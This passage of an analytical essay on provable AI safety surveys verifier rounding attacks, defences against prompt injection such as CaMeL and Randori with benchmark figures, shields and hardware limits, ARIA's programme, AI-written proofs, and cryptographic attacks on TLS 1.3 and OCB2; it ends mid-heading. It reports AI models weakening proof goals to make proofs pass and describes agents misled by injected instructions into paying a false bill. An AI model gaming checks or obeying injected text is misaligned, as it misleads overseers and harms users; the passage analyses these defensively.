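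Suppose a car brakes when a network's output is at least 1, and the network computes (*s* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, where *s* measures how strongly the sensors detect an obstacle. Over the real numbers this equals *s*, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes whenever *s* is at least 1. But the car's computer rounds 1 + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, so when *s* = 1 the output is 0 and the car doesn't brake. If the computer calculated *s* + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) instead, it would get 1.

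Training is unlikely to produce this network, but a dishonest supplier could build it. In 2021 Jia and Rinard demonstrated an attack of this general kind by constructing networks that made a verifier give wrong results. They also attacked ordinary trained image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust around certain images. They searched for cases where the robustness held so narrowly that tiny rounding errors could change the label, and found altered images within the proved limit that the running network misclassified.

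Engineers can guard against this by proving a margin. If a computer adds *n* numbers whose absolute values total *S*, the rounding error is at most about (*n* − 1) × *S* × 6 × 10^−8 at this precision, whatever the order of the additions. For a thousand numbers with a total of 1,000, that is 0.06, so a proof that the right label leads by 0.2 at that step would still hold. For the braking network, *n* is 3 and *S* is about 200 million, so the bound is about 24, far too large for anyone to prove that the car brakes at *s* = 1.

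In a deep network, a worst-case bound on rounding errors grows quickly, as the bound on approximation errors did in the compact proofs. A verifier that allows for rounding may therefore fail to prove true claims.

The verifier also has to account for the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network. Some verifiers round carefully in their own calculations but bound the network's exact mathematical output, which can differ from what the deployed machine produces. Researchers later defeated such verifiers with networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic. If a company reduces the weights to eight bits to run the network on a cheaper chip, the original proof does not cover the modified network.

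This matters when an adversary chooses the input or supplies the network. For most inputs it makes no difference, because the right answer scores well above the others.

### What a certifier would need to know

A certifier learns very little from the label "formally verified" alone. Red Sky Alliance describes a review procedure from Kobeissi's paper that needs only a text editor and standard command-line tools. The reviewer looks for markings and build settings that exclude code from proof, compares the specifications with the published standards, confirms that the proofs are actually sent to a solver, and checks the marketing against these findings.

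The most basic information is which parts of the system the proof covers. A useful description lists each component, the property proved about it and the platforms covered. For the email gate, the list should show whether the proof covers the code that connects to the mail server, and whether anything else on the machine can send mail.

The certifier should ask how the company has tested each assumption outside the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit is a good model because it tests only the places where the proved parts meet everything else. For the gate, that means delivering messages twice, cutting requests in half and crashing the machine between sending an email and logging it. The certifier should ask the same about axioms, because a solver doesn't check whether they are true. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on.

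It also matters who wrote the specification and what they based it on. Symbolic Software found the wrong constant by comparing Cryspen's specification with a public standard. When an AI company writes the rule for its own gate, there is no such standard to compare the rule with, so the certifier would have to write the rule or at least test it on cases with known answers. One evaluation at zero would have exposed the decompression error, and emails at 1:59 and 2:01 are enough to show which meaning of "an hour" a company has chosen.

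Finally, the certifier needs to know whether the company reruns every proof for each release. An independent rerun, on the exact source and build settings used for the product, is better. Kobeissi recommends that developers flag slow proofs instead of leaving them out. A proof that takes all night to check is a nuisance to a programmer who changes the code many times a day, but a certifier has to check it only once per release.

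## Which safety mechanisms around a model can be proved

Premise 3 is much easier to satisfy for some safety mechanisms than for others. A company that doesn't want its AI agent to leak customer data could train the model not to leak it, filter the agent's messages, restrict where data can go, or limit the connection in hardware. These options differ a great deal in what people can prove about them and in how much useful work the agent can still do.

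### Trained behaviour and learned filters

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will follow a rule such as "never reveal customer data". Companies rely on training anyway because it's flexible and makes the model only slightly less useful.

A learned filter is a second network that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. The code around it is ordinary software, so developers can prove that every outgoing message passes through the filter and that no flagged message leaves. But this doesn't show that the filter flags the right messages. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. The same rate is much better against accidents, where it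 stops 99 of every hundred leaks. False alarms also make a filtered system less useful. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a company that sends 10,000 emails a day would have about a hundred of them blocked.

### CaMeL

In a prompt injection, an agent reads a web page or email that contains instructions and follows them as if they came from the user. A language model receives the user's request and the outside content as one stream of text, and according to Willison there is no known reliable way to make it follow only the user's request. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is designed to limit the damage when a model follows injected instructions.

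Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. When the plan needs something from the notes, the interpreter asks a separate quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but can't use any tools.
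3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise require the user's approval.

The privileged model never receives the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to the plan. A malicious note could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but the address would be labelled untrusted, and the interpreter would prompt the user for approval before sending anything. However, people who get too many of these prompts start approving everything, and someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

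Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 malicious goals (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Other teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that it blocks attacks very well but completes far fewer ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. Both papers promote rival designs, and the version adapted for *SecureClaw* may perform worse than the original, so these figures may somewhat understate CaMeL's performance.

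*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measures how much of this loss in task completion comes from the policies. Using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks, each run three times, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. CaMeL kept its two models separate in both cases, so the drop comes from checking the labels. In attack runs that completed, pooled across two tested models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 succeeded with them.

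How useful the policies are depends on whether anyone is trying to get past them. They almost halve the number of completed tasks and stop fewer than 1% of the benchmark's attacks, which looks like a poor tradeoff. But those attacks are fixed, and a real attacker would look for the kind that works.

### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found cases where CaMeL's interpreter fails to track a label. They built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used Lean to prove a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, their trusted results have the same probabilities, apart from the effect of runs that never finish. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model.

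The agent Randori practises each plan on simulated tools before it uses the real ones. The plan can also "endorse" an untrusted value, explicitly treating it as trusted, when the user's task requires it. With GPT-5.2 and label checking always on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file requests. If someone replaces the file with a false bill, a rule about where data came from can't stop the attack, because the user wanted the agent to trust the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to endorse values and reran two of the models, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 56 of 96 ordinary runs instead of 67.

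*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before the agent uses any tools. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every path through them. The checker can test the plan against rules about the order of events, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval", and rules that something must eventually happen, such as closing or escalating every incident ticket. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and revises the plan. The translation allows any loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker catches violations that occur only after many repetitions, but it also rejects some safe plans.

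*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a compiler in a similar way. In its example, an agent prepares a bibliography, and every entry must come from a particular database. The agent can write any program, but the programming language gives database entries a special type that the agent's own code can't create. If the program tries to add an invented entry, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. The agent could still choose an irrelevant paper from the database.

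These guarantees depend on tools whose calls have a clear meaning. A command to send a particular email to a particular address means the same thing every time, while a mouse click might log someone in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The adapted version retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks. It guarantees that the agent follows a path in the original plan, but a misleading screen can still affect which path it takes and where it clicks.

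### Backup controllers and shields

Run-time assurance lets a complex controller operate a system while a simpler component keeps the system from crossing a limit. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the main controller and switches to a backup if the system would otherwise cross the limit. The main controller can be a neural network of any size because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup.

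Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle and moving at *v* metres per second. The backup brakes at *b* = 7 m/s², so it needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The monitor checks every *T* = 0.1 seconds, and the car can't accelerate faster than *a* = 3 m/s². The worst the main controller can do between checks is accelerate as hard as possible. The monitor therefore leaves it in charge only if

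*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

At 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, this distance is about 16 metres. If the condition holds, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the main controller does until then. If the condition fails, the backup brakes immediately, and the previous check guarantees enough room to stop. By induction, a car that starts far enough away never hits the obstacle.

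The proof assumes that the sensors measure *d* correctly and that the brakes work as specified. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 25 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle. The monitor also makes the car somewhat less useful, because it will sometimes brake when a good driver would have steered around the obstacle.

An AI agent needs a safe backup too. Stopping is a reasonable backup for an agent that sends emails, but it may be dangerous for one halfway through transferring a hospital's records.

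Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield uses a model of the environment to predict which actions are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. It blocks these actions and lets the system choose among the rest.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) compared ordinary training with shielded training, using thirty trials of each. Shielding reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour from 8,723 to 38 in a taxi-driving game, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world. The shield didn't know in advance how these environments worked, so the results show how much it helped but don't prove it safe. With an accurate model of the environment, a shield can provide a guarantee, but often only a limit on the probability of a violation. The shields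 in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, used risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in one environment, and a few violations still occurred in training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives an example of how a shield can reduce an agent's performance. The agent had to reach a goal without running out of fuel, and the shield kept sending it back to refuel. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent never reached the goal. An unshielded agent often reached it in under thirteen steps by risking running out of fuel.

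### Controllers that come with a certificate

The car's safety depends on the quantity *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is how much room would be left if the backup braked now. This is a barrier function, because it has three properties:

- It is at least zero in every starting state.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.
- No step the controller takes can change it from non-negative to negative.

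These conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state. Under full braking, *d* and *v*²/(2*b*) both shrink at *v* metres per second, so *h* stays constant. A barrier function serves the same purpose as the inductive invariant for the email gate.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a tank, and *x* is the difference from the target in degrees. At each step the controller changes *x* to *x* + *u*. If a verifier proves that *u* is between −0.5*x* and −1.5*x* whenever *x* is between −10 and 10, then each step at least halves the size of *x*. The Lyapunov function *V* = *x*² then falls to at most a quarter of its value at each step, and after ten steps the temperature is within 0.01 degrees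 of the target.

A version of this also works for systems that involve chance. Suppose *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *V*. If *V* starts at 0.001, that probability is at most one in a thousand, however long the system runs.

Such functions are often impossible to find by hand for complicated systems, but researchers can train a neural network to represent one. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI can do the difficult search while a small trusted program checks the result. But the checker has to confirm the conditions in every state the certificate covers, which takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. Splitting each variable's range into a hundred pieces gives 10,000 boxes for two variables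 and 10^20 for ten. Better methods can skip most of the boxes, but this approach works best for systems with few variables and well-understood physics, whereas a conversation with a chatbot has no equations of motion to start from. The controller also has to stay in the region the certificate covers, even if it could do more outside it.

### Limits in hardware

A small circuit can enforce a limit on a data centre's outgoing traffic that software can't change. Chip designers could prove that the circuit enforces the limit, since it needs little more than a counter and a clock. If the limit is one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model out takes about 93 days. That rate still allows about 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for a thousand users who each read thirty tokens per second.

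The proof would not show that the factory built the circuit as designed, or that data can't leave through another cable or on a hard drive. The bandwidth limit does almost nothing to stop the theft of a password, because a password takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to send. It also prevents legitimate uses that need more bandwidth, such as generating video.

### What limits can and cannot do

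| Mechanism | What someone can prove | What stays unproved | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour of a large model | Almost nothing of practical value | Whether the model follows its rules | Little |
| Learned filter | Every message passes through the filter | Whether the filter recognises harm | Harmless messages that it blocks |
| Permission or information-flow gate | Which actions can run and where data can go | Whether a permitted action does harm | Small for simple rules, over half of tasks in some tests of CaMeL |
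| Backup controller or shield | The system stays within a limit, if its model is right | The model and the sensors | Risky but useful actions |
| Controller with a certificate | The system stays safe or reaches its target, if its model is right | The model and the sensors | Anything outside the certified region |
| Hardware limit | How much passes through one channel | What passes through other channels | Legitimate use above the limit |

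Most of these proofs limit what a model can do without establishing what it is trying to do. Partial exceptions include a Lyapunov function, which shows that a controller reaches its target, and CaMeLoT, which can show that a plan closes every ticket. But in both cases someone has already written the goal as a formal specification.

A limit can also prevent a system from learning to be safe. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shield blocked unsafe actions during training, and some agents got no feedback about which actions were unsafe. Once the shield was removed, these agents broke the safety rules more often than agents that had trained without one, because they had never needed to learn what to avoid.

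Limits bound the loss a model can cause, even though it can still do harm using only permitted actions. An agent that is allowed to pay bills can pay a false one, as Randori did. But if a gate allows at most £2,000 of payments a day and an accountant reviews them every week, a completely compromised agent can lose at most £14,000 before someone notices. Garby and colleagues similarly argue that, in plans without endorsements, a model controlled by an attacker has no authority beyond its tools, as long as the developer has labelled the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

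I think this reply is good when harm grows with the amount of something a gate can count, such as money or bandwidth. Even then, the company has to count across all its agents, because a thousand copies with a daily limit of £2,000 each can lose £2 million a day. The reply is much weaker when one permitted action is enough to cause serious harm. An agent can stay within its hourly email limit and still send someone instructions for making a toxin. To prevent this, a company needs a filter or a well-trained model, and it can't prove that either will work.

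### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build provable mechanisms around AI has changed direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". According to Ammann, who succeeded him, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

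In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than before, and he thought ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a new demonstration.

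ARIA later dropped its next round of funding for applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to provide AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Once people can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper around another copy protects them much less.

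Ammann wrote in a May 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA is funding teams that work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs, while another team attacks the results.

ARIA's reasons for the cancellation concerned the speed of AI progress and what governments and companies were likely to agree to, so the cancellation doesn't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But it means the programme won't soon provide the demonstration that would have best supported premise 3. Ammann still mentions systems with a main controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application.

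### Proofs written by AI

ARIA's bet on cybersecurity depends on AI making proofs cheaper, and there is good evidence that it already has. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of code, some already deployed and some experimental, for Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt. AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems, using 125,000 lines of proof. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of code, which at three dollars would total about $50,000.

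For comparison, the seL4 proof took around 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. But an operating system kernel is a different kind of program, and the estimate for SymCrypt leaves out years of work on the tools, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much work AI saves. A better comparison is within the same project, where verifying one part of ML-KEM originally took about six months. An agent can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

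Trying to prove the code correct also exposed bugs. One function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers were equal and 0 otherwise. It combined the differences into a single number, subtracted one, and shifted the result right by 8 bits when it should have shifted by 16. If the lists differed in every bit position, the combined difference was 65,535, and the function returned 255, as if they were equal. The function's specification is a single line, and the agents couldn't prove that the function met it until someone fixed the code.

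Costs elsewhere vary with the difficulty of the theorem and the method:

| Work | Reported cost of using AI |
|---|---|
| Attempting each theorem in a set of 244 | Less than one cent |
| Proving one condition about a C program | $0.36 or $1.03 on average, depending on the benchmark |
| Formalising a proof in about 2,000 lines | About $140 |
| Proving one research-level theorem | $975 on average |

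These figures come from *VERITAS* (2026), *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) and *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) respectively. The last paper also estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. It multiplies the number of goals by $12.60, the average cost for a system that solves only 54% of problems on one mathematics benchmark, so the real cost could be quite different.

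Proofs are also getting cheaper. On seven hard proofs from SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8 and was the only model tested that completed all seven. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports solving every problem on two of five program-verification benchmarks. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that success in formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code, which has far fewer benchmarks.

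Making proofs easier to produce helps most with mechanisms that already have a formal specification, such as gates, monitors and cryptography. It doesn't solve the problem of how to define terms like "pedestrian" or "harmful advice".

Nobody needs to read the 125,000 lines of proof for SymCrypt, because Lean checks them. But people must review the theorem statements carefully, because Ho and colleagues found that models still attempt proofs by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions. Ho and colleagues write each specification to match the published standard line by line where possible, and run it on official test cases. They also have to trust the compiler, the programs that translate Rust into Lean, and their description of how the processor behaves.

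AI can also write the specifications, but this step is unproved, and its mistakes are the hardest for a checker to catch. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn a user's request into formal rules. Ordinary code then checks that each rule refers to real tools and has the right form. If the user asks the agent to get approval before disconnecting *any* computer, and the language model writes a rule that covers only servers, the rule will pass this check. The model checker can then approve a plan that disconnects a laptop without asking anyone, because the plan satisfies the rule.

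## How proof has figured in choosing cryptographic standards

Premise 5 is that standards favouring proof lead people to build better mechanisms. Cryptography is a good test of this because its standards bodies have spent decades deciding how much weight to give proofs.

### What cryptographers mean by "proof"

Cryptographers use the word for reductions, protocol analyses and verified implementations, which support quite different claims.

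A reduction shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. Michael Rabin published a simple example in 1979. The owner of a key picks two large secret primes and publishes their product *N*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by *N* and keeps the remainder. Breaking the scheme means finding a square root of that remainder without knowing the primes.

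Suppose *N* is 77 and a researcher has a program that finds such roots. The researcher picks 10, whose square leaves remainder 23, and gives the program only the 23. There are four possible roots (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the program has no information about which one the researcher picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the researcher has found that 77 is 7 × 11. Breaking the scheme is therefore about as hard as factoring *N*. The reduction doesn't show that factoring is hard, and nobody has proved that it is.

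An attacker can use the same calculation to factor *N* if the key's owner will decrypt 23 and reveal the answer. So a reduction means little until people agree on what the attacker is allowed to do.

A machine-checked protocol analysis covers the messages that computers exchange. The model often treats the ciphers as perfect and lets the attacker read, block, change and send any message. A proof in such a model might show that no sequence of messages lets the attacker impersonate a customer, but it would not reveal a weak cipher.

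A verified implementation, such as the verified parts of libcrux, is a program with a proof that it computes what the standard describes. If the standard describes a weak scheme, the verified program is just as weak.

### How NIST chose AES

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for designs for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted fifteen candidates, published them, invited everyone to attack them, and in 2000 chose a Belgian design called Rijndael. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that security was the most important criterion, followed by cost and then by characteristics such as flexibility and simplicity. Ease of analysis affected how far NIST trusted the analysis it had, though it was not a separate criterion.

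No finalist came with a proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem, and ciphers of this kind normally don't. NIST relied instead on the failure of attempts to break them. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and analysts usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds. By 2000 they had attacked up to 7 of the 10 rounds that Rijndael uses with its shortest key, and up to 9 of the 32 rounds in Serpent, another finalist. One proposed measure of safety divides the total number of rounds by the number attacked, which gives about 1.4 for Rijndael and 3.6 for Serpent.

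NIST declined to rely on this measure, partly because it penalises designs that attract more attackers. A simple cipher may attract more attackers because it looks easier to analyse, while a complicated one may have a clean record only because few people had time to understand it.

Simplicity was also hard to judge. Several commenters called IBM's entry, MARS, complicated, but in one set of implementations it needed fewer lines of C than Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish. NIST did find a definite advantage in Rijndael and Serpent's use of only XOR to mix the key into the data. XOR outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so analysts could follow a difference between two messages through the cipher quite cleanly. Analyzing the other finalists required more estimates.

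Serpent had a simple structure and what NIST called a high security margin. NIST chose Rijndael as the AES, despite calling its margin only adequate, because it also wanted a flexible cipher that ran fast on many kinds of machine. It considered scoring the candidates numerically but dropped the idea because people couldn't agree on the weights. Nechvatal and colleagues admit that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". The guess has held up well, since AES is still widely used and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

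### The post-quantum competition

NIST opened another competition in December 2016, for public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. Reductions are common for such schemes, so NIST had to decide how much weight to give them.

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* assumes that someone attacking general-purpose encryption can choose up to 2^64 ciphertexts and see them decrypted. The attack succeeds if the attacker learns anything about the contents of any other ciphertext. Rabin's scheme, in the simple form above, would fail this test at once. Entrants didn't have to prove that their schemes passed, but NIST would consider any available proof. It noted that proofs generally depend on unproven assumptions, though they can rule out common kinds of attack or connect a new scheme to a better-studied problem.

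In its security criteria, NIST says that simple schemes tend to be better understood, all other things being equal, as do schemes based on established research. *Algorithm and Implementation Characteristics (Evaluation Criteria)* (2017) separately lists "relative design simplicity" among the characteristics NIST would judge.

In practice, NIST chose among candidates mainly on the evidence of attacks, which its *Third Round Status Report* describes as the basis for many of its decisions. Of 82 submissions, seven became finalists in 2020, including a signature scheme called Rainbow. Late in the third round, after about four years of public scrutiny, researchers recovered a Rainbow private key at the lowest security level in a little over two days on one laptop, and NIST dropped the scheme.

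Among the remaining candidates, the quality of the underlying assumption was more like a tiebreaker. NIST was confident in the security of three similar encryption schemes, Kyber, NTRU and Saber. It chose Kyber, now standardized as ML-KEM, partly because it found the hard problem behind Kyber "marginally more convincing" than those behind the other two and liked the Kyber team's detailed security analysis. Speed and patents also influenced the choice.

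Simplicity had a clearer effect on the choice of signature schemes. Falcon uses floating-point arithmetic, and NIST worried that its complexity could lead to programming errors that weakened security. Dilithium has a simpler design and needs fewer resources, so NIST made it the primary recommendation. NIST decided to standardise Falcon as well because a Falcon signature, unlike a Dilithium one, fits in a single internet packet. This is close to the weak form of the argument for provable designs, since most users get the design that is easier to implement safely and those with a special need can still use the other.

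NIST also chose a third signature scheme, SPHINCS+, which is much larger and slower but doesn't depend on lattice problems. Dilithium and Falcon both do, so one breakthrough could break both. NIST is still looking for alternatives. In 2026 it moved nine more signature schemes into a third round after eighteen months of public attack and testing, according to Quantum Computing Report.

In *ML-KEM Evaluation Report* (2026), Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues at the company PQShield assessed a similar mix of evidence for CRYPTREC, a Japanese project that evaluates cryptography: ML-KEM's proofs, the known attacks, and the ways its implementations can leak secrets.

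### Formal analysis of TLS 1.3

TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Researchers found most flaws in earlier versions after release, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, then patched them. For version 1.3, released in 2018, the IETF working group worked on the design for four years, through 28 drafts, and several teams analysed drafts as they appeared. Some teams wrote reductions on paper, while others, including Bhargavan and Kobeissi as co-authors, built machine-checked models.

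Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, and proved that it met its main security goals. When they added a proposed feature that let a server check a client's identity after the connection was open, they found an attack.

The attack involves a client, Alice, who visits a malicious site while the site's owner, Mallory, connects to Alice's bank. TLS lets two computers that have met before resume with a shared key instead of sending certificates again. The attack runs as follows:

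1. Mallory sets up a shared key with Alice and another with the bank, and gives both keys the same identifier.
2. Mallory resumes both connections and copies the random values from each one into the other, so the opening messages match.
3. The bank asks Mallory to prove who she is. Mallory passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a summary of the opening messages. Mallory forwards the signature, and the bank accepts Mallory as Alice.

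Alice's signature covered nothing specific to Mallory, because a resumed connection doesn't include the server's certificate. In the final standard, the signature also covers a message containing a code computed from the connection's keys. Alice's connection to Mallory has different keys from Mallory's connection to the bank, so Mallory can no longer reuse Alice's signature with the bank.

This flaw would have been hard to find by testing because it requires two simultaneous connections combined with resumption and late authentication, and each works properly alone. It was found in a draft, so the working group only had to change a document to fix it.

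The proofs still left a gap for devices that start with a shared key instead of certificates, because they assumed that no device would use the same key as both client and server. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron described an attack, which they called Selfie, on devices that do. An attacker can reflect such a device's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but treats the connection as one with its partner.

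TLS 1.3 also dropped many old features that attackers had exploited, so formal analysis can't account for all of its better record. But Cremers and colleagues' correction to the draft is direct evidence for premise 5, since early analysis changed what people built.

### The IETF's triage team

The analyses of TLS 1.3 covered the protocol as it stood in 2018, but people keep proposing extensions. In March 2024, Connolly (*Proposal*) suggested a panel of experts to advise on which changes need new analysis. The resulting Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT) aims to preserve existing security properties as the protocol changes and to make sure that people understand any new ones, according to the IETF's *FATT Process Overview*.

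When someone proposes an extension to TLS, the working group's chairs can ask its formal analysis triage team (FATT) whether the extension needs formal analysis. The team may answer that no analysis is needed, that someone can update an existing proof on paper, or that the change needs a formal model. The working group then decides by consensus whether to require the analysis. If it does, the team can help match the draft's authors with researchers who can do the work. The IETF's *TLS FATT*, a set of slides, says that the team's membership is public but its deliberations are private, and that each draft gets a contact person.

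The first case was RFC8773bis, a proposal for combining certificates with a key the two sides already share. The chairs asked the group whether to require formal analysis. A message in the thread *Consensus call for RFC8773bis Formal Analysis Requirement* says that the panel wasn't anonymous and that its feedback included complete input from every member. A participant in another thread, *FATT Process*, recalls that the group wanted more analysis but disagreed with parts of the chairs' proposal.

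The process was still unsettled in 2026. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in May, lists problems from the analysts' perspective. Analysts want a clear way to contact the team, replies within a reasonable time, and a way to stop other working groups from bypassing the process with TLS-related proposals.

This arrangement is more flexible than requiring a proof for every change. A change to a label may need no analysis, while a new way of authenticating clients may need months of it. The drawback is that it relies on a small group of specialists to judge how much analysis each change needs.

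### OCB2 and the condition nobody checked

OCB2 uses a cipher to encrypt a message and attach a tag, a short code that reveals tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that forging a tag would require breaking the cipher. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included OCB2 in a 2009 standard. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing a single suitable encryption.

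The forgery takes only simple algebra. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and any value XORed with itself cancels out. *E* is the cipher with its secret key, *ℓ* is a public constant for the length of a full block, and *L* is a secret value that changes with each message number. OCB2 hides blocks with multiples of *L*, using arithmetic in which 6*L* = 4*L* ⊕ 2*L*.

For a message with two full blocks, *M*₁ and *M*₂, the encrypted blocks are:

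*C*₁ = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *M*₁)

*C*₂ = *M*₂ ⊕ *E*(4*L* ⊕ *ℓ*)

For a message with one full block, *M*, the encrypted block is *M* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*) and the tag is *E*(6*L* ⊕ *M*). The attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Get the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is *ℓ*. Then *C*₁ is 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*).
2. Send the recipient the single block *C*₁ ⊕ *ℓ*, with the same message number. The recipient decrypts it to 2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*.
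3. Attach the tag for that message, which is *E*(6*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ *ℓ*). This simplifies to *E*(4*L* ⊕ *ℓ*), which equals *C*₂ ⊕ *M*₂, and the attacker knows both of those.

In the attack on OCB2, the recipient accepts a message that nobody sent. OCB2's proof relied on a theorem about a component that applies a mask, such as 2*L*, either before and after the cipher or only before it. The theorem is correct, but it holds only if no mask is used in both ways, and OCB2 didn't meet that condition. In the attack, the sender applies 2*L* before and after the cipher, while the recipient applies it only before.

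Inoue and Minematsu found the gap while studying the proof for educational purposes, and first tried to repair it because they believed the design was secure. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers could recover whole messages. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced that OCB 2.0 should no longer be used, and ISO (2020) removed it from the next edition. The attacks don't work on OCB3, the successor to OCB 2.0, but in 2023 researchers found that OCB3's proof also depended on an unstated condition, which fails when message numbers are short.

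OCB2's proof was written on paper for people to read. If someone had stated the theorem and its condition in a proof checker, they could not have applied the theorem without proving that the condition held. So OCB2 is a good argument for machine-checked proofs. It also suggests that a proof can discourage other people from looking for flaws. Inoue and Minematsu say that people widely believed OCB2 was secure because of its proofs, which may be why such a short attack went unnoticed for fourteen years.

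### SIKE and the assumption that failed

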